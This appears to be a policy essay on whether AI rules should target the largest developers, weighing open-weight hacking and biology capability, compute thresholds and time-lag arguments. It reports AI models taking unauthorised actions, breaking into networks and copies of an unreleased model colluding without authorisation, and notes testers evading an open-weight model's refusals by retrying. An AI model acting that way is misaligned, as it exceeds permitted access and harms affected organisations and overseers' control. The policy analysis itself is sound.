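This kind of behaviour can also occur when a model is meant to have internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

These incidents are good evidence for regulating the company as well as its released products. The OpenAI model caused harm without being released, and better communication between OpenAI's teams might have prevented the harm. A law that applied only when a developer put a model on the market would have applied too late.

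These incidents are much weaker evidence that large developers are more dangerous than small ones, because the list of four large companies partly reflects who looked for incidents. Anthropic found its first three by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Google confirmed its incidents about seven weeks after Irregular notified the companies concerned, and only once a newspaper had the story. A small developer that runs few such tests, or never reads the logs, has nothing to disclose.

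Most of the break-ins also required no exceptional skill. Claude and Gemini got in largely through weak passwords, exposed credentials and well-known techniques. Anthropic's fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By June, an open-weight model had matched the finished version on a set of British government hacking tasks. This doesn't show that the open-weight model would be as reckless, but it probably had the skill to do similar damage. The OpenAI break-in was more sophisticated, but OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

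### Hacking ability in open-weight models

In April 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, announced that it would give Mythos Preview only to a small group of trusted organisations because it considered the model's level of hacking ability too dangerous for general release. Fortune (2026) reported that the programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase.

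Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested closed and open-weight models on the same simulated attack, called "The Last Ones". Each model starts inside a corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The closed-model results come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and the open-weight results come from UK AISI.

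| Model | Release | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Closed | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Closed | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zhipu GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | Got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Open | Got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025 |

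The simulated network had no defenders, so a model that finishes the attack might still fail against a well-protected company. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Two months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, the best open-weight model in these tests was well short of it. The gap was still large in July, when UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could not fully exploit any of the 41 browser flaws in their test. In autumn the gap was less clear. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Six to seven months before October is March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. An index that averages many tests can't show whether GLM-5.3 could complete the same attacks as Mythos Preview, but an open-weight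 model that can is probably months away at most.

The test results showed a large gap between Mythos and open-weight models on the hardest attacks. This suggests that Uren (2026), writing for Lawfare in June, was premature in thinking that open-weight models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. But Uren was only months early, and was right that withholding one model couldn't keep the capability scarce for long.

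The same level of hacking ability is also harder to control in an open-weight model, because the developer can't monitor or ban users, and users can usually undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of UK AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Cost is also little obstacle, since a long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices.

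Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, is a counterexample to the premise that the largest firms are the main source of risk. In 2024 and 2025 it was below both California's revenue threshold and Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold. Its open-weight models have since led these hacking measurements, yet neither threshold would have covered it unless its revenue or spending rose sharply in 2026.

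It is harder to find out how much harm open-weight models have done. People began calling October 2026 "Black October" because so many critical software flaws were disclosed that month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his view of the danger in response. But defenders often find the disclosed flaws first, and researchers with closed models find them too. Anthropic can describe attempts to misuse Claude for hacking and biological work because it can see what its users do. Nobody has a comparable record for models that people run on their own machines, so public reports of misuse will tend to make closed models look like the larger problem.

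### Biological capability

The four-to-seven-month lag applies only to hacking, and UK AISI warns against extending it to other fields. In biology, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July.

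Open-weight models have since passed Opus 4 in general ability. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored higher in January 2026 than any model had by the end of June 2025. If biological knowledge rises with general ability, an open-weight model reached the level that worried Anthropic within about eight months. That is a big assumption, because developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, and answering questions about a pathogen is different from helping someone succeed in a laboratory.

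A developer can check for this before it publishes a model. In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b with open weights, OpenAI deliberately trained a copy to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology. The copy still did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below its "high" danger level. A law could require every covered developer to run such a test, but that would not help with developers the law doesn't cover.

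Specialised biological models are a different problem, because they can be both small and useful to experts. Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute released with open weights in 2025, learned from DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so the usual rule of thumb gives

6 × 4 × 10^10 × 9.3 × 10^12 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Training Evo 2 took less than a quarter of the computation set by Europe's threshold and about a fiftieth of that set by California's. At $2 per H100-hour, it would cost roughly $3 million. In September 2025 a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked in the laboratory. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Someone who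 downloads the weights could try to train the model further on the excluded genomes.

No plausible size threshold for frontier developers would cover an organisation that trains only a model like this. The American laws would probably exclude the organisation even if it used far more compute, because a model trained on DNA is hardly a foundation model trained on broad data and designed for general output. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal explicitly excludes narrow, single-purpose systems.

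A compute threshold can handle this case better. President Biden's revoked executive order on AI had a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. The lower threshold would have covered Evo 2. It would still have gone out of date as methods improved, but lowering it would not have brought in every chatbot company, because it applied to only one kind of training data.

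### The proliferation objection

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the largest developers might be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, but they think it would still be necessary because of the risks that the newest systems pose. These would include new kinds of risk, such as a model deceiving its developer, and greater degrees of existing risks, such as a more autonomous model giving more help with a weapon.

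The claim about risks different in kind has held up well. Ball and Ramakrishnan published it a year before the OpenAI incident, in which copies of an unreleased model worked together in ways nobody had authorised. The spread of older models does not make such an event less likely or less serious.

The claim about risks that differ in degree is weaker. If a leading developer blocks requests for help with a particular attack, and an open-weight model can give the same help six months later, the safeguard denies attackers that help for six months. After that, it prevents only the additional help that newer closed models could give. That additional help could be considerable for cyberattacks but small for a weapon that needs only a fixed set of steps. Duties to prevent misuse therefore lose much of their value as capability spreads, while duties to secure weights and keep control of internal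 models do not.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider three ways to deal with the remaining risk and are not satisfied that they solve it:

- **A second set of rules for firms behind the frontier.** This could work if few firms had the dangerous capability, but they doubt that this would last.
- **Restrictions on using or possessing powerful models.** They think these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between governments.
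- **Heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.** They consider this amply justified, and expect frontier models to be among the best tools for it.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, to which both of them contributed, recommends something like the second set of rules. It counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best, and recommends a basic level of audit for such systems and a stricter one for the companies nearest the front. GLM-5.2, which is four to seven months behind on hacking, would count as frontier if it lagged by a similar amount in general performance. But because the definition moves with the best systems, a model that could help with a weapon would stop counting as frontier after a year or so, while its weights stayed in circulation and it remained just as dangerous.

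### How much time the lead buys

The best argument for concentrating on the leading developers is that their lead gives everyone else time to prepare. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as a window in which defenders can act. A law can help by making leading developers report a dangerous capability early, protect their weights, and give defenders access before the public gets it.

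A delay of a few months gives defenders useful time to patch software. If open-weight models trail Mythos Preview by the usual four to seven months, they would match it between August and November 2026. Project Glasswing gave large technology companies and a bank a head start on finding their own flaws. In late October, Lambert guessed that more people and money were going into patching, and he took reports of strained emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. He also expected the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. But a patch protects only those who install it, and a hospital or water company with old equipment may need much longer than seven months to do so.

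Biological defences take longer to put in place. A government could tighten screening of synthetic DNA orders fairly quickly, but it takes years to develop vaccines, stockpile protective equipment and improve ventilation in public buildings. A six-month lead leaves very little time for that, so a lead that helps a lot against one danger can be almost useless against another.

Theft could also end the lead overnight. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but that a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and there is no reliable way to prove that someone has deleted every copy. The risk of theft makes security at the leading firms more important, which favours a developer-level trigger. But a law that applies only to those firms would not restrict whoever holds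 a stolen copy.

### The Closing Window

Barnett's *The Closing Window* examines how the spread of capability affects governments' ability to halt or slow AI development if they later decide they must. The plan it considers would ban training above a set amount of compute, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the ban easier to evade.

Better algorithms weaken such a plan. Governments have to keep lowering the limit, as with any compute threshold, and eventually the necessary training run becomes small enough to fit on a cluster that nobody monitors. In Barnett's extreme case, a single consumer graphics card is enough. Since nobody can make researchers forget a better method, the loss of control would be almost impossible to reverse.

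A high-end gaming card that averages 10^14 operations a second completes about 3 × 10^21 in a year. If a dangerous capability first appears in a training run of 10^27 FLOP, efficiency has to improve about 300,000-fold before one card could reproduce it in a year. By a rough calculation, that takes about 12 years if efficiency triples annually, five and a half if it improves tenfold, and three if 60-fold. The calculation ignores the card's limited memory and assumes that better methods help small runs as much as large ones, which the experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give reason to doubt. The real time could be much longer. But a group with a few hundred cards would reach that point years before a person with one.

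Technical controls may not arrive in time. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations securely would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the controls could become common just as a single gaming card became enough to develop dangerous capabilities.

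If dangerous training became cheap enough for one person with a graphics card, a developer-level trigger would work no better than a compute threshold, because that person would have no revenue or research budget worth measuring. Firm size outlasts training compute as a way to find the companies at the frontier, but neither would be a reliable way to find danger under those conditions.

Barnett disagrees with Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly about what to do before then. Ball and Ramakrishnan would use regulation to learn about the newest systems and invest in defence if dangerous capabilities spread. Barnett doubts that anyone could contain a catastrophically dangerous model once it existed, and so wants governments to keep the ability to prevent its training. The choice between these approaches depends largely on whether defence can keep up, which looks more achievable for software flaws than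 for engineered diseases.

Barnett agrees that developers should report their models' capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and that employees who raise concerns should have legal protection. As long as only a few companies can train the most dangerous models, a size test is a practical way to decide who must report. Barnett adds that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and that governments might recognise it only after passing it.
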